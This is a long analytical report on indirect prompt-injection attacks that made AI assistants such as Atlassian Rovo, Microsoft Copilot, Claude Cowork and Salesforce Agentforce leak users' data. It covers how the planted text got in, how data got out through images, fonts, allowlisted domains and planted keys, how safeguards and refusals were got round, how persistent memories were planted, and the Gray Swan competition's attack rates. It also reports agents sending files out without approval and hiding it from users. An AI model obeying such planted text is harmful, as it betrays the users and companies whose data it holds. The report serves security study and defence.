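Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's products Jira, where teams track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they write shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an employee who uploaded a guide to organising tickets and asked Rovo to apply it. Following a hidden instruction in the guide, Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added the results to an attacker's web address and opened that address without asking anyone for approval.

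Rovo's tool for opening web pages accepted addresses that the model had just composed. The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic apply in their own products would have blocked those addresses. Rovo also displayed images from outside addresses, which gave attackers a second way to send data out.

Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organisation, but the theft still worked when PromptArmor tested that setting. It stopped Rovo from searching the web but left on the separate tool that opened search results, which was not clear from the setting's name. An administrator could have discovered this by turning web search off, asking Rovo to open a page on a server the company controlled, and checking whether the request arrived.

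PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although in its demonstration the employee had to upload the attacker's file. The instruction could also have arrived in a customer's support ticket or through a connector, without the employee uploading anything. The attack could steal any data Rovo could reach, including data from connected services outside Atlassian. If the employee reopened the conversation later, they saw sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the transfer.

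PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaws on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but sent nothing more for over two months despite several reminders. PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. This warned customers, who could at least restrict what they connected to Rovo, but it also showed attackers a method that still worked.

### Outsiders, shared search and changing exits

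The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Entry | Permissions and reach | Exit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Message in a public channel | The employee's; private channels | Link that the employee clicks | August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Outside email | The employee's; mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | Image, by way of Teams | By June 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Shared document, invitation or email | The company's connections; mail, calendars and documents | Image | By December 2025 |
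| Rovo | Uploaded file, support ticket or connected data | Rovo's access; tickets, documents and connected services | Page-opening tool or image | None when PromptArmor published |
| ReLeak | Outside email | The employee's; mail, chats and files | Image by way of Bing, generated file, or code sandbox | September to November 2026 |

Only the Slack AI attack required an account in the organisation. In the others, the planted text arrived in emails, documents and support requests from outsiders, which companies need to accept to serve their customers. Removing former employees' accounts or requiring stronger passwords, both standard defences against intruders, would not have stopped those attacks.

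The assistant retrieved the outsider's text alongside the company's secrets because it searched both together. Enterprise search is useful because one query covers mail, files and chats, but it selects results by relevance, and a stranger's email can seem as relevant as a company file. Restricting access to data that is shared too widely within the company would still leave that email in the results.

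Four of the five attacks used an image to send data out, although Microsoft had repaired that route in Bing Chat in 2023. Researchers know to look for it, so it probably makes up a larger share of published reports than of all possible ways to send data out. ReLeak shows how new abilities can add other routes. Saving files and running code made Copilot more useful to employees, but each ability came with a connection to other Microsoft systems that someone had to secure separately. The repair of EchoLeak had closed the route through Teams but had not made Copilot reliably ignore instructions in an outsider's email.

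These exits also make a theft hard for the company to investigate. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) advises investigators to match three records: the outside email, the employee's request to Copilot, and the request that carried the data out. A company can find the email in its own mailboxes, but the outgoing request is harder to find. In EchoLeak and in ReLeak's Bing attack, the company's network logs would have shown a browser contacting a Microsoft address, which is routine. In the attack through generated files, as in ShadowLeak, the request came from the vendor's servers and would not have appeared in the company's network logs.

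## Tenant isolation and data that leaves through approved services

In EchoLeak and ReLeak's Bing attack, stolen data left through Microsoft's own web addresses, which companies that use Copilot have good reason to allow. Tenant isolation, which customers might expect to prevent this kind of theft, usually works in only one direction.

Tenant isolation stops one customer from reading what another has stored, but it doesn't stop a tenant's assistant from sending data to storage that another customer controls. Suppose Priya's company and an attacker both rent storage from the same provider. The attacker can't open the company's salary file directly, but if a planted instruction makes Priya's assistant upload it to the attacker's storage, he can open it from his own account. To the provider, this looks like one customer uploading a file with a valid key and another reading his own files, both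 of which isolation is designed to allow.

### When separation between customers fails

Asana, which makes project management software, had a failure of inbound isolation in 2025. On 1 May it released a connector that let assistants such as ChatGPT query a customer's projects and tasks. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other services. UpGuard (2025) reports that on 4 June Asana found a bug that could have let people using the connector see other organisations' data. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that this data could include task details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected.

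The bug was in the connector's code, so training the model to resist planted instructions could not have helped. With no attacker or planted text involved, an assistant could have followed its user's request exactly and still returned another company's tasks.

Asana took the connector offline, fixed the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. SANS's *NewsBites* dates the shutdown to 5–17 June. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the connector and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests it could not rule out such access.

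### Why an approved domain is a weak limit

The thefts described below did not require a fault like Asana's. Most of them got past a domain allowlist, which checks only the name of the server a request is going to. Many shared services use the same server name for every customer and tell customers apart by the key or account details inside the request. A company that allows the name therefore allows its assistant to reach every account on the service.

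PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes this weakness in several domains that companies commonly approve. Coding agents need npm, a public library of software packages, but anyone with a free account can publish there. GitHub, where programmers share code, also accepts uploads from anyone. A company might approve every address ending in amazonaws.com so that an agent can reach the company's Amazon storage, but an attacker can rent storage with the same address ending.

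PromptArmor advises companies to approve the exact address they need. That works for Amazon storage, where each customer can have a separate address. It doesn't help when all customers share an address, so PromptArmor also suggests asking whether an attacker could supply their own key or have data sent to a location they control.

Some allowlists include services whose normal function is useful to attackers. In November 2025, Willison noted that the default allowlist for the browser in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included webhook.site, which lets anyone create an address and read the requests sent to it.

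### Anthropic's file service

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox. In October 2025, the sandbox's default network setting let code contact only a short list of domains, mainly to download software packages. Rehberger noticed that the list included api.anthropic.com, which other companies' programs use to access Claude and which also accepts file uploads.

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes a document that contained planted instructions and a key to his own Anthropic account. When the user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude looked up the user's last conversation, saved it as a file and used the key to upload it to Rehberger's account.

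Rehberger's attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused to follow the planted text for a long time, apparently because the text contained a visible key. He eventually got past this by mixing in harmless code. The network control did not block the attack. He reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic's reporting programme closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October Anthropic told him that this had been a mistake and that such flaws were in scope.

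The route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft. The user gave Cowork a folder of property documents and uploaded a Word file disguised as a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for an agent. The file contained hidden instructions for Cowork to upload the largest document it could find, again with the attacker's key. Cowork did so without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a separate test the more resistant Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to the attacker's account.

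*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a third attack, which needed no folder or uploaded file. A link opened Claude with a harmless prompt already typed in, but the link also contained instructions that the text box didn't display. When the user pressed Enter, Claude searched their past conversations for sensitive material and uploaded it.

Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text as a prompt under the attacker's key, but he explains in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (2026) that this would have failed because account holders cannot read back prompts sent with their keys. Uploaded files, however, stay in the account. The attacker cannot download them directly but can ask Claude to read them out. An approved service is therefore useful to a thief only if it accepts data and lets the thief read it.

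This route can also carry far more data than a web address. Paul's lists of links leaked one letter per request, whereas Rehberger gives an upload limit of 30 MB and Luz gives 500 MB per file. At those sizes, the loss depends mainly on what the assistant can reach and what it can be made to collect.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says of the Cowork case that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an entry permits every function available at that domain. A capability in Hardy's sense would have been much narrower, letting Claude use only one particular account.

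### A Google form and an expired domain

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, blocked images from unfamiliar domains but allowed docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can accept an answer written into a web address. Opening the address submits the answer.

According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asked the assistant only for a summary of recent mail, but a planted email made it write the user's messages into a web address for the attacker's form and display that address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the messages to the form. One answer from the assistant could leak the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40.

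PromptArmor reported this on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first patch on Tuesday and continued making repairs until 11 January. Removing Google from the list would not have been enough, because the assistant's web search could open any address, including one on the attacker's server.

The allowlist in Salesforce's Agentforce, a set of AI agents that work with a company's customer records, failed for a different reason. In an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security planted text through the public form that potential customers use to make enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent added customers' email addresses to the URL of an image.

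Salesforce allowed images from my-salesforce-cms.com, but the domain's registration had expired and anyone could buy it. The researchers bought it and received the data. No other customer held an account on this domain. The allowlist entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it, but it identified the domain only by name, and a domain's owner can change.

Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed new protections on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, began checking the agents' links against a list of trusted addresses. This list is another allowlist, so Salesforce still has to track who owns each domain on it.

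### Copilot Cowork and links that need no login

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's mail, Teams chats and files. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes a theft that combined features with legitimate uses:

- Cowork asked for approval before it sent messages to other people, but not before it sent them to its own user.
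- Those messages could contain images from outside websites.
- Cowork could create download links that worked for anyone who had them, without a login.

A planted instruction in a skill file made Cowork create links to the user's recent files, add those links to image addresses and send the images to the user in Teams. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker's server, and the attacker could then download the files.

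Much like one of Hardy's capabilities, such a link protects data only while it stays with the people meant to hold it. An outsider could read directly from the victim's tenant because Microsoft's storage correctly accepted a valid link, although this looks like a failure of inbound isolation.

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but with so few, the true success rate for that planted text could be as low as about 50%. PromptArmor also tested Opus 4.7 and found that it searched more thoroughly for recent files and so leaked more of them.

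Administrators can block downloads from a SharePoint site or for files with a given sensitivity label. This prevents Cowork from creating the links, but employees can then view the files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. That may be acceptable for a small set of payroll files, but few companies could work this way with all their documents.

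PromptArmor later found another way for data to leave Copilot Cowork. The agent ran code in a sandbox meant to block network access, but a file-copying service outside the sandbox would fetch any address it received. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a script in a skill used this service to fetch commands from the attacker and return the results. The script kept running after the user clicked stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

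### Limiting traffic to the right account

In his October 2025 report, Rehberger proposed restricting the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's Anthropic account. Anthropic's fix for Cowork is similar. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the user's own computer. A proxy there now intercepts traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session. It rejects requests that carry an attacker's key, even though they go to the same address.

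The check has to happen on the user's side because an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks like any other request from the attacker's account when it reaches Anthropic's servers. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, because the key is in the encrypted part of the request.

Pluto Security examined Cowork from outside and found that the proxy decrypts only traffic to Anthropic. The proxy allows connections to GitHub and the package libraries npm and PyPI if their domains are on the list, but it can't identify the account being used. An attacker who planted a GitHub key might still receive data this way, although Pluto Security does not report such a theft. Cowork can also control the user's Chrome browser, which runs outside the virtual machine. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools also bypass the network controls.

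Anthropic describes this repair only for Cowork. When Luz updated his account of Claudy Day on 27 May 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw but was still addressing the file uploads. A later report, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, describes an attack that used the same upload route from Anthropic's desktop program, where one click on a link submitted the attacker's prompt. Anthropic fixed the one-click flaw by requiring the user to press send, but that fix did not change the upload route.

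Microsoft offers companies a broader control called *tenant restrictions*. The company's network or managed laptops add a header identifying the company and its policy to sign-in requests. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, then refuses sign-ins to any outside tenant that the policy does not allow. If a program on Priya's work laptop tried to sign in to an attacker's Microsoft tenant and upload the salary file there, Entra would block the sign-in.

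An attacker could avoid signing in on Priya's laptop by signing in elsewhere and planting the resulting access token, much as Rehberger planted his key. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* lists a preview feature that blocks such tokens and anonymous access to Microsoft Forms, SharePoint files and Teams meetings. The protection depends on how a company applies the policy. Skyhigh Security's *Tenant Restrictions in Microsoft O365* states that adding the header through a web proxy does not block anonymous access.

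The "universal" version of Microsoft's tenant restrictions requires a licence and either a program on each device or a link to the company's network. Entra Diff's *Global Secure Access and Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026) records that Microsoft edited its page on this version in July and removed a passage about blocking outside tokens. The page now describes a control on sign-ins, so a company that relies on the token block should test it.

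Tenant restrictions would not have stopped any of the thefts in this section. The attackers received data through Anthropic, Google or their own website, and none of these routes involved signing in to another Microsoft tenant. Even in the Copilot Cowork case, the attacker would download the files on his own computer, where the company's policy does not apply. For each case, the table compares the effect of an account check like Rehberger's with that of other suitable measures.

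| Case | Effect of limiting traffic to the user's own account | Other measures that would have closed the route |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's file service | Blocks the upload | Removing the sandbox's access to api.anthropic.com |
| Superhuman | Blocks the Google route only if it also covers forms that need no login; leaves web search open | Blocking outside images and addresses composed by the assistant |
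| ForcedLeak | None, because the attacker owned the whole domain | Removing the expired domain from the list |
| Copilot Cowork's download links | None, because the links went to the attacker's website | Blocking outside images in the agent's messages, or blocking downloads |
| Asana | None, because the fault let data in from other tenants | Correcting the connector's code |

Checking the account can also fail when the attacker can read something inside the victim's own tenant. Willison (2025) describes an attack that Cato Networks demonstrated on Atlassian's MCP connector, in which an outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee used an assistant to process the ticket, the assistant could copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The data stayed in the company's own account, so only a rule about who could read the ticket would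 have caught the transfer. Information-flow control provides such a rule through its lists of permitted readers.

### Personal accounts

Maria has no equivalent of tenant restrictions for her personal accounts. Tenant restrictions require an administrator, a licence, and devices or a network that the company manages. An employer can use them to stop staff from signing in to personal Microsoft accounts on work laptops, but this protects the employer's data, not the data in those accounts.

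Maria does benefit when a vendor builds the check into its product. Cowork's proxy rejects an attacker's Anthropic key without her having to find a setting or know what a key is. Her choices for other destinations are usually coarser. According to Anthropic, users of one Claude product for searching scientific literature manage the sandbox's allowed domains on their own computers by default. Adding a domain doesn't restrict the sandbox to the user's own account there. If Maria added docs.google.com to reach her own documents, she would also allow requests to a stranger's form.

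She could switch off network access for the code Claude runs, an option Rehberger lists, but she would have to give up the tasks that need it. Otherwise she has to rely largely on her own attention. Anthropic advised Cowork's first users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, which Willison called unfair to people who are not programmers. Asking for approval more often may not help much, because Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

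## One vendor's consumer and enterprise assistants compared

The attacks described so far hit products from many companies, so it is hard to tell whether they differ because of the kind of assistant or the company that built it. Microsoft makes both kinds, Copilot Personal for individuals and Microsoft 365 Copilot for organisations. Varonis compromised both through links, and Johann Rehberger did so through planted documents.

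This is the closest thing to a matched comparison in the published reports, but it is much looser than an experiment. The cases are few and have the usual limits of vulnerability reports, and the researchers tested the products months apart, while Microsoft was changing them. The cases can't show which product resists more attacks, or whether another vendor's two assistants would compare the same way.

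### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Both of Varonis' attacks begin with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contains a prompt. Many AI sites accept such links so that people can open the assistant with a question already entered. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) notes that other security firms had already studied these links in ChatGPT and Perplexity, so Microsoft's assistants are not the only ones that accept them.

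If Maria clicked a Reprompt link while signed in to Copilot Personal, Copilot immediately ran the prompt in the link as if she had typed it. The prompt instructed Copilot to put her username into an address on the attacker's server and open that address. As safeguards, Copilot usually required a reason before opening an address and could remove sensitive details from it first.

The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the address as part of a picture puzzle. To get past the second, they told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from its first request but left it in the second.

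The attacker's server then replied with a further instruction. In Varonis' demonstration, the server sent successive requests for the user's local time, their location, any other information Copilot had about them and a summary of their last conversation. The server could base each request on the previous answer, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab, and it did not need any connected accounts.

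Varonis said in January 2026 that Reprompt did not affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. That was true of the attack as a whole, but the same kind of link also worked in the enterprise product's search page, which looks up an employee's mail, meetings and files. Taler writes in SearchLeak, which Varonis published that June, that this surprised the researchers because enterprise products are supposed to have additional safeguards.

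Two safeguards stood in the way of SearchLeak. Microsoft wrapped any web code in Copilot's answer in a block that made the browser display it as plain text, so an image address in the answer would not load an image. The page also had a *content security policy*, a list of sources from which the browser may load images, fonts and other items, and the attacker's server was not on it.

The first safeguard acted too late because Microsoft added the protective block only once Copilot's answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The researchers got round the policy by pointing the image at Bing, which was on the list. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it, so Bing's server contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text.

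These safeguards made the attack harder to build. The attacker needed three separate flaws, and fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Two of the three were ordinary web bugs with known fixes. With Reprompt, by contrast, the researchers got past the safeguards largely through the wording of their prompts.

The safeguards did not reduce what Copilot could look up. If Priya, the payroll employee, had clicked the link, Copilot would have searched with all her permissions and could have reached any salary files it had indexed. Taler's worked example takes only the subject line of one email, but a subject line can contain a login code, which a thief may be able to use if they get it within a few minutes.

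It is less clear that the enterprise product was better protected than the consumer one. Reprompt sent data out by having Copilot open a page, so the attack does not show how Copilot Personal handled images. Copilot Personal may have had the same two safeguards.

### The dispute over SearchLeak's severity

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels SearchLeak "Critical", the top rating on the company's own scale, but gives it 6.5 out of 10 under CVSS, the industry's standard scoring system, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this, saying the database also shows 6.5. The database may have changed its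 entry between the two reports.

The two numbers differ on a single question, whether the victim has to do anything. The record in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) gives 7.5 and assumes that the victim does nothing. Microsoft's record assumes that the victim has to act, and is otherwise the same. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack and rounds up to the next tenth:

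- **Victim must act:** 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, which rounds up to 6.5
- **Victim does nothing:** 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5

Since SearchLeak needed a click, 6.5 is the correct score under these rules.

Neither score is much help in comparing an enterprise flaw with a consumer one. CoSnitch, Varonis' later one-click attack on Copilot Personal, scored 8.8, higher than SearchLeak, even though SearchLeak could reach a whole company's shared files. CVSS doesn't account for how many people's data an assistant can reach, but it does raise the score if an attacker can alter data as well as read it. CoSnitch let the researchers write to Copilot's memory, which may explain its higher score.

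### Copirate 365

Rehberger presented Copirate 365, a set of attacks on both Copilots, at the 2026 DEF CON security conference in Singapore. He put the instructions in documents that the user opened or uploaded, not in a special link, so these were indirect prompt injections, unlike Reprompt and SearchLeak.

In the enterprise product, the data left through a new feature that previewed web pages Copilot wrote during a chat. As Rehberger explains on Embrace The Red, the preview removed ordinary images, so he asked Copilot to write a page that loaded outside material in as many ways as possible. The preview did not remove one of them, a background image set in the page's style rules, but the content security policy still limited where such an image could come from.

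Rehberger then tried fonts. A web page can link to a font file, and the browser fetches the file to draw the letters. Like an image request, this request can carry data in the address. The policies he found were looser for fonts than for images, and they let the browser contact his own server.

The attack still depended on the user switching to the preview, because Copilot showed the page's code by default. Rehberger added a request for the preview to the planted text, and Copilot then opened it reliably. After that, the user only had to type a greeting to Copilot for an email to be stolen. Rehberger demonstrated this in Word on the desktop and in the web versions of Word and Excel.

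Microsoft 365 Copilot's policies also differed from one Microsoft program to another, because the page that hosts Copilot sets the policy. A company that had checked Copilot's image rules in the chat page would have learned little about its rules in Excel. Rehberger found lists that included Microsoft's test systems, entries containing what looked like employees' usernames, and an older Microsoft hosting domain where customers control some of the addresses.

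Rehberger also planted lasting instructions in the enterprise assistant's memory by hiding them in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one, then asked whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's instructions. In this technique, which Rehberger calls *delayed tool invocation*, planted text makes the assistant wait for a later event, here the user's reply, before it uses a tool. This often gets past safeguards that would stop an immediate attempt.

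Whenever the user later mentioned a password in any conversation, the saved instruction made Copilot open a preview whose font address contained the password. The only sign that the instruction had been saved was a small note under the user's message saying that Copilot had updated its memory. Planted text could also delete memories, which would help an attacker remove the evidence.

Copilot Personal had similar weaknesses. Text in an uploaded file could make it save false facts to its memory. The version built into Microsoft's Edge browser also had a tool for opening web pages, and Rehberger used it to send out everything Copilot had remembered about the user. A reply to a harmless question again triggered the attack. He did not show a lasting leak like the one in the enterprise product, and he is unsure whether the two consumer flaws ever existed at the same time.

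A few weeks before the conference, Rehberger tried the Edge attack again, and Copilot consistently blocked the file. He infers that Microsoft had added filters and further training. He doubts that either Copilot had adopted ChatGPT's check that an address is already public, which would have blocked a newly composed address.

### Reach, persistence and records

The table compares the attacks as the researchers demonstrated or described them.

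| | Reprompt (consumer) | SearchLeak (enterprise) | Copirate 365 (consumer) | Copirate 365 (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Prompt in a link | Prompt in a link | Uploaded file | Shared or uploaded document |
| User action | One click | One click | Asking for a summary, then replying | Typing a greeting; to plant a memory, asking for a summary and replying |
| Reachable data | Name, location and past chats | The employee's mail, calendar and indexed files | Saved memories | The employee's mail, chats and files |
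| Exit | Page opened by Copilot | Image, by way of Bing | Page opened in Edge | Web font |
| Persistence | Continued after the tab closed | None shown | False memories | Memory that leaked later passwords |
| Logging | None for an administrator | Audit log of Copilot use | None for an administrator | Audit log of Copilot use, without memory changes |

Malicious instructions enter both products in nearly the same ways, and stolen data always leaves when a program fetches an address that contains it. The products differ mainly in the data they can reach. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's work data as soon as the company switches it on, and much of that data concerns colleagues and customers. Copilot Personal started with access to less, but it can reach more with each account the user connects, such as the Gmail account in CoSnitch. Someone who has connected a mailbox and a file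 store to a consumer assistant may therefore have as much of their own data at risk as an employee does.

The products also differ in who can investigate. Microsoft keeps an audit log of enterprise Copilot use in Purview, its set of tools for managing company records. An administrator can search it to find out, for instance, whether anyone used a certain sensitive file in a Copilot prompt. Maria would have no such log. After a SearchLeak attack, Priya's company might find a search in the log that she did not remember making. The log might not show that the search came from a link, but the company could compare it with its web records. Taler advises security teams to look for Copilot links that contain encoded instructions.

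Rehberger's most lasting attack changed Copilot's memory, and the enterprise audit log did not record such changes, according to Microsoft documentation he quoted on 13 April 2026. Memory was nevertheless on by default. Microsoft said administrators could turn it off for some or all employees but could not restrict what kind of information it stored.

Administrators could search for and delete Copilot's memories, which it keeps in a hidden folder in each employee's mailbox. They could see what Copilot remembered at the time of the search, but had no record of when a memory appeared or what had been there before. Turning memory off stopped Copilot from using saved memories but did not delete them, so a planted instruction could presumably take effect again if someone turned memory back on. Deleting the chat in which the attack took place would not have removed the instruction either, because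 saved memories outlast the chats they come from.

Microsoft has since narrowed the gap. In August 2026, it announced a way to keep earlier versions of memories for security investigations, with release planned for September (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) reported on 4 October that companies could now set how long Purview preserves edited and deleted memories. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) described the same change later that month.

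If an attacker plants a memory and then has Copilot delete it, a company with such a policy should still be able to find the old version. An audit log would record each change as an event that security staff could set an alert for. Microsoft's announcement mentions preserved versions but no log entries. Without an alert, an investigator would first need a reason to look in a particular employee's mailbox.

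Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that the feature behind Copilot's memory now also learns from Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails, and that administrators and users can only turn the whole feature on or off. An outsider who can email an employee might therefore be able to influence what Copilot learns, though the post does not describe such an attack.

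### Time from report to repair

Microsoft runs both Copilots on its own servers, so neither Maria nor Priya's employer could install a fix early. The table shows how long Microsoft took to fix each flaw, with a range where the researchers gave only a month or a span of dates.

| Attack | Product | Reported | Repaired | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Consumer | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 |
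| Copirate 365, memory | Consumer | October 2025 | 6 December 2025 | 36–66 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 |
| EchoLeak | Enterprise | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Up to 161 |
| Copirate 365, font | Enterprise | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 |
| SearchLeak | Enterprise | Not stated | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Enterprise | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 |
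| ReLeak, generated files | Enterprise | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 |
| ReLeak, Bing image | Enterprise | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 |

The exact dates for Reprompt come from Red Hot Cyber. Taler's account of SearchLeak does not include the date Varonis reported the flaw, and 4 June is the date of Microsoft's advisory, so the repair may have come earlier.

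Microsoft took longest to repair a consumer flaw, CoSnitch, but it repaired the consumer memory flaw faster than most of the enterprise flaws. These repair times therefore aren't evidence that business customers get quicker repairs. Microsoft repaired all three ReLeak flaws faster than EchoLeak and the font exit, which may mean it has become quicker at repairing the enterprise product. But the flaws also needed different amounts of work, and there are too few cases to tell whether that explains the difference.

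Microsoft fixed the parts of an attack at different times, which made some delays worse than their length suggests. It blocked Rehberger's method of planting memories in the enterprise product on 6 December 2025, but attackers could still send data out through fonts until March 2026. Unless Microsoft also removed the memories already planted, one saved in November could have kept leaking passwords for three months after the December fix.

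Fixing one vulnerability also did not always protect against the next attack. Microsoft dealt with SearchLeak by 4 June 2026, but within about eleven weeks Cato's researchers reported that ReLeak could again send data out through Bing. Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak by blocking the link or adding the protective block sooner, without changing what Bing would fetch. ReLeak began with an email, so a fix to the link would not have affected it.

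## Experiments on whether models follow planted instructions

Experiments count both successful and failed attacks, so they can estimate how often a model follows planted text it has read, which is one of the four factors in the formula for expected loss. Researchers who report a flaw such as ReLeak describe the attack that worked but seldom count failed attempts.

### What an attack success rate counts

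In these experiments, researchers give an assistant a task, let an attacker write part of the material it will read, and define the attacker's goal, such as sending a particular file to a particular address. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the planted text achieves that goal.

Success rates from tests with different goals are not directly comparable. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in product information to make a personal agent promote one product, and counted a success when the user chose that product. The planted text raised the success rate by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one of three test environments. Language models played the users. No private data reached the attacker, so the result concerns manipulation rather than data theft.

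Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. In a *static* test, researchers replay a fixed list of planted texts, such as the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and rewrites the text. A developer can do well on a static test by blocking the listed wordings, but a real attacker can try others.

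### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and with government AI institutes from Britain and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was already working for a user, and could write one fixed part of the outside material that the agent read next. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the participant had to write a marketing email that would make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In other scenarios, the agent edited code or operated a website through screenshots.

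In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether its reply revealed the attack.

Attacks succeeded at least occasionally against every model, from 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded against Kimi 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini.

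These rates understate the risk of data theft in one respect, because they count only attacks that the assistant hid, and a file is stolen even if the assistant mentions it afterwards. Without the requirement to hide the attack, the rate was about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the most resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from submissions. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit only the attacks that looked promising for judging. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which is closer to what a defender faces.

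They describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a stranger writing to Maria would not. The organisers also had vendors turn off the filters that normally screen a model's input. But the rates are averages over all participants, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information could do better than the average, so I would not treat 0.5% as an upper bound.

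Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which at least made it hard for them to favour one company's model.

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the participating models and two others. Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had probably made progress, but the comparison favors the newer model because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

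Some attacks worked in other scenarios and against other models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The leading developers have since released newer models, and Gray Swan has held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. Its results should be better evidence about products than tests of the model alone.

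### Figures from system cards

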